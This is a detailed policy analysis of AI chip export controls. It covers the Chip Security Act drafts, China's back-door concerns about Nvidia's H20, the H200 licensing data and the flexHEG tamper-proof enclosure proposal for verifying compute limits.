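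The June version is therefore a useful guide to what Congress may pass, but the Senate wording could differ. The table compares the June version with two earlier House versions.

| | As introduced, May 2025 | Draft of August 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted methods | Mechanisms that verify location; no list of examples | Site audits, certification by US-headquartered companies, delay checks, or other ways to verify location | Similar list, but Commerce can also accept attestations from other reliable organisations; other methods need only show that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination |
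| Deadline | 180 days | One year | Report to Congress by day 210, proposed rule by day 270, final rule within a year |
| Duty to report | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The same | Commerce may require a report when a check cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be |
| Stronger mechanisms | Study within one year; Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Study within two years; Commerce must require the improvements it identifies | Study within two years; Commerce may require improvements |
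| Other countries | Possible looser controls where chips have the mechanisms | Also lets Commerce use the foreign direct product rule on rival chips | Keeps the possible looser controls, drops the separate rule on rival chips, and allows requirements to vary by region |

If the president signs the June text in late December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its report by late July 2027, propose a rule by late September, and issue the final rule by the end of the year. The companies would have only about three months between the proposal and the final rule, which is one reason the bill relies on techniques that are already feasible when it becomes law.

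Across successive versions, the sponsors replaced a fairly specific demand with a broad instruction. The original bill also told Commerce to study ways to verify what a chip was computing and to alter the functions of smuggled chips. Both provisions were gone by August 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's March version as requiring reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable". In June Huizenga replaced this with a requirement that follows Commerce's own recommendations, so a cautious Commerce Secretary could choose fairly weak mechanisms and still comply.

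The change in reporting is more mixed. The June text lets Commerce decide whether to require reports, but it broadens what can trigger them. Under the 2025 drafts, an exporter had to report only when it had credible information that a chip had moved, which a careful exporter might avoid learning. Under the June text, Commerce could require the exporter to report and explain any location check that still gives no answer after a reasonable time for repairs.

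The June text also does not direct Commerce to require a remote "kill switch", a feature that stops a chip working outside a permitted area, or a location mechanism that needs hardware changes. Companies could therefore comply quickly through firmware, but this would give weaker protection than hardware changes.

### Whether the technology is ready

An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible, according to Eastland. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that prototypes work, that Nvidia accepts it can verify location in software, and that the chips already transmit detailed data about temperature and power. Supporters now have the stronger case on feasibility, because Nvidia itself is telling customers to use such a tool. The industry's complaint about testing still has some force, because the system may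 fail against customers who don't want to cooperate, and Nvidia has not shown how it performs against them.

The bill's flexibility reduces the technical risk but creates a risk that checks could be fooled. Companies could comply through periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, without any signal from the chip. Supporters say this would cover data centres that are disconnected from the internet for security, but the Super Micro defendants allegedly fooled a roughly similar inspection. Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoted by Eastland, described the bill as one under which every exported chip "should be tagged", which goes further than the June text.

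Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, sensibly objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when inspectors will arrive can borrow chips for the day or prepare replicas. The June text keeps the word but would not stop Commerce from requiring surprise visits or signed replies from a random sample of chips. Most of the bill's practical value will probably depend on choices like these in the final rule.

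### What it would mean for an allied buyer

Suppose a Japanese company buys 5,000 Nvidia GPUs for a data centre in Osaka. Under the June text, the chips would need a security mechanism even though Japan is a close ally, because the requirement covers every foreign country, while the same chips in Ohio would not need one. Commerce could make the checks lighter in Japan than in Malaysia, perhaps by accepting an annual inventory in Japan and requiring both delay checks and inspections in Malaysia.

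An American cloud company with a data centre next door could take an easier route, in which it or its subsidiary attests that all its chips are accounted for, provided it keeps continuous control of their operation, repair and disposal. The Japanese company could do this only if Commerce decided that it, or someone vouching for it, was reliable. Allied companies might reasonably object that a security law had given their American competitors a commercial advantage.

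The buyer would also have to accept that the US government may know where its chips are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that companies, not the government, would prove that chips remain in authorised places. But the June text would let Commerce verify a chip's ownership and location itself and keep records of every covered chip and its current user. Commerce would have to explain in its proposed rule how the system could operate in countries with data-privacy laws or laws that keep data within their borders. This may help in the EU, though it does not settle who else could see the records.

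Allied governments have no formal role in this. Commerce would consult other US departments, companies and researchers, but the bill, unlike the MATCH Act, does not tell it to negotiate with allies. The clause on reliable organisations offers the most promising way to involve them. For example, Commerce could use it to accept an auditor approved by the Japanese government. In return, Japan could ask for faster licences, which the bill invites Commerce to recommend for countries whose chips have the mechanisms. Two or three such arrangements could begin a shared standard.

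### What it would mean for a designer outside the United States

The chip's designer would have to do most of the technical work. It would build in protected storage for the private key, write the firmware that responds to a landmark server, and keep the reference records used to check the replies. Avellar and Grunewald also expect designers such as Nvidia and AMD to set up the landmark servers. A government can specify how a check should work, but it cannot easily add one without the designer's cooperation, because the chip runs only firmware the designer has signed.

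A foreign designer would probably face the same duties as Nvidia. The June text defines covered products by their export classification, not the designer's nationality, and US jurisdiction extends to chips that TSMC or Samsung makes with American tools. A Korean company shipping a powerful enough AI chip from Taiwan to Germany would need a mechanism that Commerce accepts. Under the November 2026 rule, the company may already need Commerce's approval or authorised status before the foundry can release the chip.

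Smaller chip designers would pay more per chip. If the landmark servers cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, a designer with a million chips in use would pay $2.50 to $12.50 a chip, while one with 10,000 chips would pay $250 to $1,250. The smaller company could rely on audits instead, or rent access to Nvidia's servers, which would show its largest competitor where its customers are. A network run jointly by allied governments, or by a neutral company under contract to them, would avoid both the high cost per chip and the disclosure, and no single country would control the clocks.

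Chips outside US jurisdiction would escape these duties. To address this, the August 2025 draft would have let Commerce extend the foreign direct product rule to competing chips. The June text would instead let Commerce waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if existing export powers had not solved the problem of unsecured foreign chips. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. This test is demanding enough that a Huawei chip made at SMIC would have to sell widely abroad before an American designer could cite it to argue for a waiver.

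Foundries are exempt from the security requirements unless they also design the chip. But the Commerce Department could require anyone involved in making chips to supply information for its register of chips. TSMC might have to tell the department which chips it made for a Korean or European designer, even though it had no duty to make those chips secure.

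## Nvidia's China chips and the fear of hidden controls

A buyer who lets a chip report its location has to trust that the feature does nothing else. In the summer of 2025, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether it could trust the H20, a processor Nvidia had designed for China. Regulators suspected that someone abroad could track the chip and switch it off. Neither they nor Nvidia published technical evidence, so the dispute settled little about the H20. But allied governments also depend on American chips they cannot fully inspect, and they would have to decide which controls to accept.

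### The summons of 31 July 2025

The United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). Chinese officials were wary of the chip's return, and on 21 July the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain back doors, hidden means of access that the manufacturer builds in. It suggested using Chinese chips in sensitive posts. That same week, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed exploring location verification for advanced chips.

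On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. Its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), justified the summons by saying that American lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were "already mature". The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risks from vulnerabilities and back doors in the H20 and to submit supporting material. The state news agency Xinhua describes the same request in its summary, carried in Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025).

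The CAC's evidence against the H20 is weak. It cited no test result and named no suspicious component, and a bill about future exports cannot show what Nvidia had put in an existing chip.

Nvidia's immediate legal risk was small. A summons is not a penalty in China, and the largest fine Geopolitechs lists is 500,000 yuan, roughly $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been more serious. The American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, seven weeks after the review began, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using its products.

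Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no back doors that would give anyone remote access or control, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). It published a longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, on 5 August (date inferred from APH Networks' *Nvidia says its chips don’t have backdoors*). The company wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It recommended independent validation as a general principle but cited no independent test of the H20.

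Better evidence would have been hard to produce. A laboratory can publish a back door if it finds one, but finding nothing doesn't rule one out, because the search may have missed a few circuits among billions. Letting a rival's engineers inspect the design would reduce the doubt, but it would also show them how the chip works.

Chinese authorities acted without waiting for proof of hidden controls. By 12 August they had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, particularly for government or national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The security concern may have been sincere, but the notices also served Beijing's aim of getting its companies to buy Chinese processors.

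### Four functions under one name

The CAC's statement covered tracking and shutdown, while Nvidia's reply covered access and control. The term "back door" was used for all four, though each requires different chip features. The table compares them with the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act and with Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service. The design column describes typical approaches.

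| Function | What a design would need | Chip Security Act | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a location | A private key, firmware that signs replies, and servers at known places | Requires a check against diversion, which can be an audit instead of a signal | Nvidia says it can verify location |
| Limit performance | A cap on speed or on links between chips, in a setting the owner cannot change | Does not direct Commerce to require it | No; Nvidia describes the program as read-only |
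| Disable a chip remotely | A way to receive signed commands, or a permission that expires unless somebody renews it | Does not direct Commerce to require it | No; Nvidia says its GPUs have no such feature |
| Read a user's data | Access to the chip's memory or its server, and a channel to send data out | Does not require it | Collects operating data such as power use and workload levels, not the user's models or files |

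Location reports need not reveal much. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, puts their accuracy at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). To guarantee that distance from the speed of light in fibre, a server would need to receive the chip's reply within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign, so the server would have to be close by. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes a start-up's test that used off-the-shelf services to locate an Nvidia H100 to within 500 kilometres. That would often identify the right country, but it is much less precise than the Fund's figure.

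Performance limits are already common in one sense, because Nvidia made the H20 slower than its best chips before selling it. A remote limit is different because someone else could change it after the sale. Kellerman quotes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for chips that slow down or deactivate themselves in unauthorised places. An earlier version of the Act would also have had Commerce assess mechanisms that degrade a chip's performance or shut it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The CAC therefore had American proposals to worry about, but it had no evidence that Nvidia had carried them out.

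A shutdown feature could disable a chip on command or when a permission expires. An owner can block a command by disconnecting the chip from the network. Disconnecting the chip would not stop a permission from expiring, but a fault at the office that renews permissions could then shut down chips whose operator has followed the rules. If a chip runs only firmware that its designer has signed, the designer could also disable it through an ordinary firmware update, although the owner might decline to install the update.

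The June text of the Act does not order Commerce to require a kill switch, but it does not bar Commerce from requiring one, and it preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export-control law. The Fund nonetheless claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. A foreign buyer who wants a guarantee would need the text to state that Commerce may not require a kill switch.

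The Fund argues that users' location data is less sensitive than what operators already collect, since patterns of power use can reveal when a company is training a model. This is a good defence of a program that reports only location, but a weaker one for Fleet Intelligence, which also collects power data.

Nvidia's own defence has also become harder to apply. In August 2025 it argued that optional software under the user's control is not a back door. Its location software, Fleet Intelligence, was optional at launch, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*. Customers can read the source code, so it is hardly a hidden control, but it is no longer optional for neoclouds outside the United States.

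### Whether a remote control can be safe

Nvidia's main objection is that a built-in remote control creates a single point of failure. It cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption device introduced in 1993. The chip protected communications, but the government could obtain the keys needed to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government abandoned the programme.

The objection is strongest against a shutdown command. Each chip would hold a public key and obey any command signed with the matching private key. If all the chips used the same key pair, a thief who copied the private key could disable all of them. An error in the code that checks commands might have the same effect even if no one stole the key. Location checks can use a different private key for each chip, so a thief who extracted one could impersonate only that chip. Someone who took over the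 servers that check locations could falsify the results but could not stop a chip's calculations.

Nvidia overstates the point. Its post lists scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the uses of its GPUs, but the June text does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms in products that are neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres. Nvidia also already controls the keys that sign its firmware. Their theft would be dangerous even without a kill switch, although adding one would make this existing weak point much more valuable to an attacker.

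Supporters of the Act reply that a location program can run without interfering with the chip's operation. The Fund describes software that the owner controls and that runs separately from their computing work, much as temperature monitoring does. If the software worked as described, it would answer most of the objection. But a program on a server can contain errors that let an intruder do more than its designer intended, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that chip security mechanisms could create new vulnerabilities. The June text would require Commerce to study that risk for any stronger mechanisms it considers later.

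Owner control also weakens enforcement, because a smuggler who controls the program can switch it off. Owners could hold the key to a shutdown feature as well. A Japanese cloud company, for example, might use it to lock processors stolen from a warehouse without giving Washington or Nvidia the same power. The feature would not stop owners from smuggling their own chips.

### Dependence among allies

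European governments have had a similar argument over the F-35, the American fighter aircraft that many of them fly. Rumours spread that the United States could disable the aircraft remotely. Kellerman reports that it has no such kill switch, but he quotes a former US defence official, interviewed by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman for Wired, who described a "kill chain" that is "essentially controlled by the United States". The aircraft needs maintenance, software updates and intelligence that come through the United States, so the US government could gradually ground it by withholding them.

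An AI chip depends less on its supplier from day to day. A data centre could probably run its existing processors for years without new firmware, though it would miss security fixes and have trouble getting replacements. A remote shutdown feature would make the supplier's leverage immediate rather than slow. The Act exempts chips inside the United States, so if Commerce later used it to require such a feature, the requirement would apply only to chips abroad.

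Europe cannot end this dependence soon. The EU wants 20% of world chip manufacturing by 2030, but Kellerman cites an estimate that it will reach only 11.7%. The European Court of Auditors concluded that the EU's Chips Act would probably not be enough to reach the target and that the Commission needed "an urgent reality check". Even if the Act succeeded, it would solve only part of the problem, because a TSMC factory in Europe could make Nvidia's chips without giving any European government control of their firmware.

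The Dutch trade minister objected that Washington was claiming authority over Dutch exports through the MATCH Act. That objection would apply at least as strongly to a shutdown key held in Washington. South Korea and Japan have the same reason for concern but more bargaining power, because Nvidia needs Korean memory and TSMC uses Japanese machines. They could refuse to cooperate unless the chips are designed so that no foreign government can shut them down.

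### From the H20 to the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, a much larger change than the earlier decision to allow the H20 again. Under a Commerce rule published on 15 January 2026, officials would review such sales case by case rather than refuse them by default. The rule also covered AMD's MI325X.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for exporting the H200 chips. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States or reduce production capacity for American customers. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Eligible chips also incurred a 25% tariff when they entered the United States on their way to China, which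 other reports describe as the government's share of the revenue. Nvidia's chief executive had separately agreed to give the government 15% of revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

On 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026. Companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS therefore approved more than six times as many chips as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates smugglers took to China in 2024. The size of the requests suggests that Chinese companies still wanted American chips after the warnings about back doors, although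 applicants may have asked for more than they expected to get.

The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US approved sales of 150,000 chips to Tencent, 75,000 to Alibaba, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. Together these make up 31% of all the chips approved. All four companies are now on a Pentagon list of companies it links to the Chinese military, but only Tencent was on it when BIS approved the sales, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

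Far fewer chips have been delivered than approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the released entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped". In July the head of BIS told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

Beijing was also restricting imports, and Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia's sales of licensed chips from the same generation came to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. That would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, far below any plausible price, so Nvidia had presumably not booked most of them as sales that quarter. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments to China. It gave no reason, but Congress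 was scrutinising its compliance with export controls at the time.

The AI Overwatch Act, part of the pending defence package, aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). President Trump already opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would matter mainly if he or a successor changed position. The H200, which is one generation older, might remain available under licence.

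### What the reversals mean for requests to allies

The H20 restriction lasted about three months. Japan took about six months to enforce the controls it agreed to in January 2023, and the Netherlands took about seven. Washington could therefore drop a new restriction before an ally's matching rule took effect. The ally's companies would have lost Chinese customers, and its government would have risked retaliation, for a policy the United States no longer followed.

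Commerce was still approving H200 licences in April 2026, which made it an awkward time for Congress to receive a bill to make the Netherlands and Japan stop selling certain chipmaking tools. November's new data-centre rule sharpened the contrast by requiring a supplier to get a licence if a foreign data centre will give Chinese companies access to the computing power of 758 H100s. The H200 has the same peak computing rate as the H100, so if Tencent's 150,000 approved chips were all H200s, they would provide about 198 times that amount. Chip sales and these rentals both need a licence, so the rules do not formally conflict. But a Malaysian or Singaporean official could fairly ask why a small rental needed such close attention after BIS had approved the sale to Tencent.

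There is a serious case for selling chips while withholding the tools to make them, because a processor adds a fixed amount of computing power, while a lithography machine can help make new processors for many years. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled H200 sales would strengthen America's "technology ecosystem", and other officials had argued that selling the H20 could slow Huawei's growth in China. But Huawei's output seems to have been small, by Kessler's own earlier estimate. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, an H200 sent to Tencent adds to China's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. The case for selling chips would be stronger if Huawei had more chips than it could sell.

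Even if the strategy is sound, its costs fall unevenly. Nvidia earns revenue from licensed chips and the US government collects a tariff on them, while ASML would only lose sales. An ally has little reason to accept this arrangement as long as Washington can approve the next chip on its own.

Policy changes also affect how far allies can trust a security feature. A government may believe what Nvidia says about its software today and still worry about what a later administration could order the company to add. Commerce took little more than a month to turn the president's December 2025 announcement on the H200 into a rule. If only a Commerce rule banned remote shutdown, a later administration might remove the ban just as quickly.

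## The flexHEG proposal for a tamper-proof enclosure

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is a proposal to put each AI chip in a secure enclosure with a second, much simpler processor that checks how the owner uses the chip and enforces rules on that use. The simpler processor's design would be public, so foreign governments could inspect it, and its owners could set it to accept new rules only when several governments had signed them. Together, these measures would give a foreign government less reason to fear a hidden off switch.

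The fullest account is a three-part report that ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned in 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering in detail. An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), argued that governments can impose safety rules on AI only if they can be sure nobody can break them.

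The idea came from the researcher David Dalrymple. In his more ambitious original version, chips would have enforced an agreed set of rules entirely by themselves, without reporting anything, and no authority would have needed to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for the first generations, because a chip cannot detect whether a calculation serves a malicious purpose and nobody could justify complete trust in an enclosure with no track record. They therefore expect occasional inspections, which require a register of owners and locations. FlexHEG would reduce what inspectors need to see, but allied governments would still have to agree on who inspects.

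### What goes inside the enclosure

The enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and the second processor, which the designers call the guarantee processor. This processor needs its own clock, secure storage for a private key and enough speed to spot-check the AI chip's work. Petrie and Aarne suggest it should be able to repeat the calculations of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip. That is a small fraction of the main chip's computing power, so the guarantee processor could be simple enough for outsiders to examine.

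In the strongest version, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne call this an interlock. It lets a verifier treat the AI chip as a black box, which matters if Nvidia will not show its designs to foreign engineers. The interlock also controls which chips work together by encrypting outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it.

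The proposal's preferred place for the interlock is the network interface controller (NIC), which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Modern NICs already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and Amazon fits its own in place of Nvidia's. But Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 chips through separate, faster links that bypass the NIC. A NIC-based design would presumably have to treat the whole rack as one unit, or read the chips' memory directly and accept some risk that an attacker had falsified the readings.

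The guarantee processor could itself contain a back door. To make this less likely, its makers could publish the design and let outsiders compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and require two of them to agree before the system acts. A government that distrusts American suppliers might find this more convincing, although each extra processor gives a saboteur one more place to interfere.

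### Following one claim from start to finish

Many proposed agreements rely on a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as a quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible. For example, several governments might agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without telling the others. This threshold limits the total amount of computing, whereas the TPP measure in US export controls limits a chip's speed.

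A Japanese company trains a model for 100 days on 20,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, which can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the chips average 40% of that speed, the run uses

20,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

where 8,640,000 is the number of seconds in 100 days. The company is within the limit and wants to prove it without revealing how it trained the model. Under the scheme that Petrie and Aarne sketch, it would do so as follows.

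1. The company switches every chip off and on again, which clears the chips' memory. Each guarantee processor starts a new session and sets its count of operations to zero.
2. During training, the guarantee processor counts the operations its chip performs. It can read the chip's own performance counters, examine the code the chip runs or estimate the number from power use.
3. Whenever a chip sends results to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a log of the operations that each contributing chip has performed so far.
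4. The receiving guarantee processor merges this log with its own. If both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher figure.
5. At the end, a guarantee processor adds up the log attached to the finished model and compares the total with the limit. It then signs a statement that this model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.
6. The verifier checks the signature against a list of public keys belonging to genuine flexHEG devices.

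The log keeps a separate entry for each chip to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's figure of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. Separate entries give the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, much less than the data AI chips normally exchange.

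The verifier learns that the total was below the limit, and can tell which model the statement concerns from a short fingerprint of the model's files. The company does not have to disclose the exact total, the number of chips, the length of the run, the code, the training data or the model itself. A verifier with access to the register of chips could still guess some of this. Petrie and colleagues call the signed records "receipts". Their main idea is that the devices combine detailed receipts locally, so that only the final one has to leave the data centre.

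This works only for claims that a processor can check by itself. A processor can't yet check a claim that a model is "safe", because nobody can define the word precisely enough. For a claim like that, the company might have to let an inspector read the detailed records in a controlled room.

### Ways around an honest count

Even if every count is accurate, the company could divide one large run into several smaller ones by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips and loading the model again as if it were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor fingerprint incoming data, then require either an auditor's confirmation that the data is genuine or proof that it has existed for a long time. They estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ and a delay of three months, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ by repeated restarts.

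The company could also secretly train a second model. At full speed, its 20,000 chips could have performed about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The declared run leaves about 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations unused, which is in theory just enough for another run at the limit. To rule this out, the company would need receipts for everything the chips did, including time spent idle or switched off. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting, and it requires much wider monitoring than a statement about one model does.

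Training several models below the limit and connecting them as parts of one larger system would be harder to detect, because each guarantee processor would record only a normal, permitted run. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single model trained with the same total compute, so a somewhat lower limit could offset part of the advantage. The receipts also cover only chips that have guarantee processors. An owner with a secret stock of older GPUs could use those instead, so the count would depend on tracking exports and factory output, as simpler security measures do.

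### From proving to enforcing

Besides producing receipts for what a chip has already done, the guarantee processor could enforce rules about what the chip does next. For example, it could block any step that would take a model above 10²⁶ operations. Other rules could require a licence for large training runs, or allow a powerful model to run only on approved chips with particular safeguards. An owner could also make a binding commitment by voluntarily accepting a rule that they cannot remove until an agreed date.

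Governments would change the rules through signed firmware updates. The guarantee processor might accept an update only if, say, three of five governments had signed it, so no government could impose a restriction alone. To make sure owners installed the updates, the processor could stop the chip unless it received a new one every three months. This would amount to a shared off switch, because three governments could refuse to renew permission for a fourth country's chips.

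To limit that power, Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline set of rules that nobody can withdraw, such as one allowing chips whose permission has expired to keep working in small clusters. But a mistake in those rules could also be permanent, since owners who benefited from it would have no reason to install a correction. Allies worried about remote shutdown might therefore prefer devices that only verify. These would give no government a new way to stop a chip, but governments would have to rely on diplomacy or sanctions when someone broke the rules.

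The choice also determines how strong the enclosure has to be. For verification, it only has to show evidence of tampering. If an owner opens the enclosure to falsify a count, the next inspection will reveal the damage, and other countries can stop believing that owner's receipts. This deters owners who want to appear compliant, and an owner who has openly left the agreement has no reason to fake receipts.

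Enforcement also has to work against a government that has openly left the agreement. Such a government would want to remove the guarantee processor and keep using the chip, so the enclosure has to disable the chip first. Petrie and Aarne list several ways to do this, including a damaging voltage surge and tiny one-time fuses built into the chip. The surge might be possible on existing designs, but the fuses require changes to the silicon. Petrie and colleagues would keep the sensors and the disabling mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

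If the chip's key is derived from physical variations in the enclosure, damaging the enclosure stops the chip from signing receipts, but the chip might still perform calculations. To prevent that, the key would have to unlock something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware. If that firmware leaked from the manufacturer, many chips could lose this protection at once.

### How many chips to inspect

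Tamper evidence is useful only if someone looks for it, but inspectors need not look at every chip. The formula for random requests to return chips, 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, works here too, with f now the fraction of chips that the owner has altered and n the number inspected. If the owner has altered 1% of a large stock and inspectors choose 300 chips at random, the chance that they choose at least one altered chip is

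1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95,

or 95%. The size of the stock hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The same 300 inspections would do for 100,000 chips or for a million.

The result depends more on how many chips the owner has altered and on whether an inspector would notice the changes. If an inspector recognises an altered chip with probability q, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − qf)ⁿ.

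| Chips altered | Chance of noticing an altered chip | Chips inspected | Chance of catching the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 300 | 78% |
| 1% | 50% | 600 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 3,000 | 95% |

Sampling is therefore a good defence against an owner who needs thousands of altered chips for a secret training run, but a poor one against model theft. A single compromised chip might be enough to steal a valuable model, and inspecting 300 of 100,000 chips would have only a 0.3% chance of finding that chip.

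Inspectors also have to choose the chips individually. Suppose the enclosure is a whole rack of 72 chips and the owner has altered every chip in 1% of the racks. Opening four randomly chosen racks would let inspectors check 288 chips, but they would have only about a 4% chance of finding an altered one, because they would have made only four random choices. The owner must also be unable to remove chips from the pool that inspectors choose from. Petrie and Aarne note that a company might report a few altered chips as lost, so inspectors would have to count a missing chip as a possible violation.

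### Four ways to change a chip

| Change | What it involves | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A program on the server's main processor records what the AI chips run | Quickest | The owner can run different software without the record |
| Firmware | The designer signs an update for processors already on the chip or its board | Quick for simple functions | Relies on the device's existing physical protection |
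| Added parts | A new NIC or other component, with an enclosure around the server or rack | 2–4 years if integration is straightforward | An attacker may be able to disconnect the added parts |
| New silicon | The designer builds the guarantee processor into the chip | 3.7–7.9 years to replace older chips in leading AI work | Cannot reach existing chips |

The times are rough estimates from Petrie and Aarne. Their figure of 2–4 years is for an outside group to develop a full system, which it might deliver through firmware as well as added parts. For new silicon, they estimate that designers would need one to four years to change all the leading chips, and that the older generation would remain useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. If Nvidia and its competitors started in December 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between the second half of 2030 and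 late 2034.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more optimistic, estimating that developers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because thousands of data centres would still need to be modified after a design had been tested. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build by 2030. Meeting the 2027 target now seems very unlikely for anything beyond a partial version.

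The research would be cheap by the chip industry's standards. Petrie and Aarne describe a $10 million to $100 million programme with four main projects.

| Project | Estimated work, in person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure from existing technology | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor, including a study of existing NICs | 12–44 |
| Accurate record of what the chips calculate | About 24 |
| Automatic checks on that record | 14 or more |

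Together these come to between 52 and a little over 92 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. The estimate for the guarantee processor has the widest range because it depends on how much of an existing design engineers can reuse. The estimate for the automatic record may be the least certain, since the record requires a new way to describe and check calculations spread over thousands of chips.

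Extra cost per chip would matter more to buyers. Petrie and Aarne guess that customers would tolerate an increase of 1–2% normally, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong support from senior leaders. For a $40,000 chip, that is $400–800, $2,000 or $8,000. Nobody can reliably estimate the actual manufacturing cost before choosing an enclosure.

### Heat, data, repairs and false alarms

A Blackwell B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater but from a much smaller surface, and the enclosure has to let that heat out. One option is to put a very thin protective layer between the chip and its cooler, but the layer would have to conduct heat extremely well. The other is to enclose the cooler too, but then air or liquid has to cross the boundary. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path to the chip.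 For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside, so no pipe leads directly to the processor. The liquid design seems better suited to new data centres, many of which need liquid cooling anyway.

Data also has to cross the boundary, and the interlock must encrypt it without slowing the chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this takes about 75 simple operations per byte. As a share of what an H100 can do, the work is

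bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵).

| Connection | Data per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chip to its memory | 3,000 gigabytes | About 11% |
| Chip to nearby chips, over Nvidia's fast links | 900 gigabytes | About 3% |
| Chip to the wider network | 128 gigabytes | About 0.5% |

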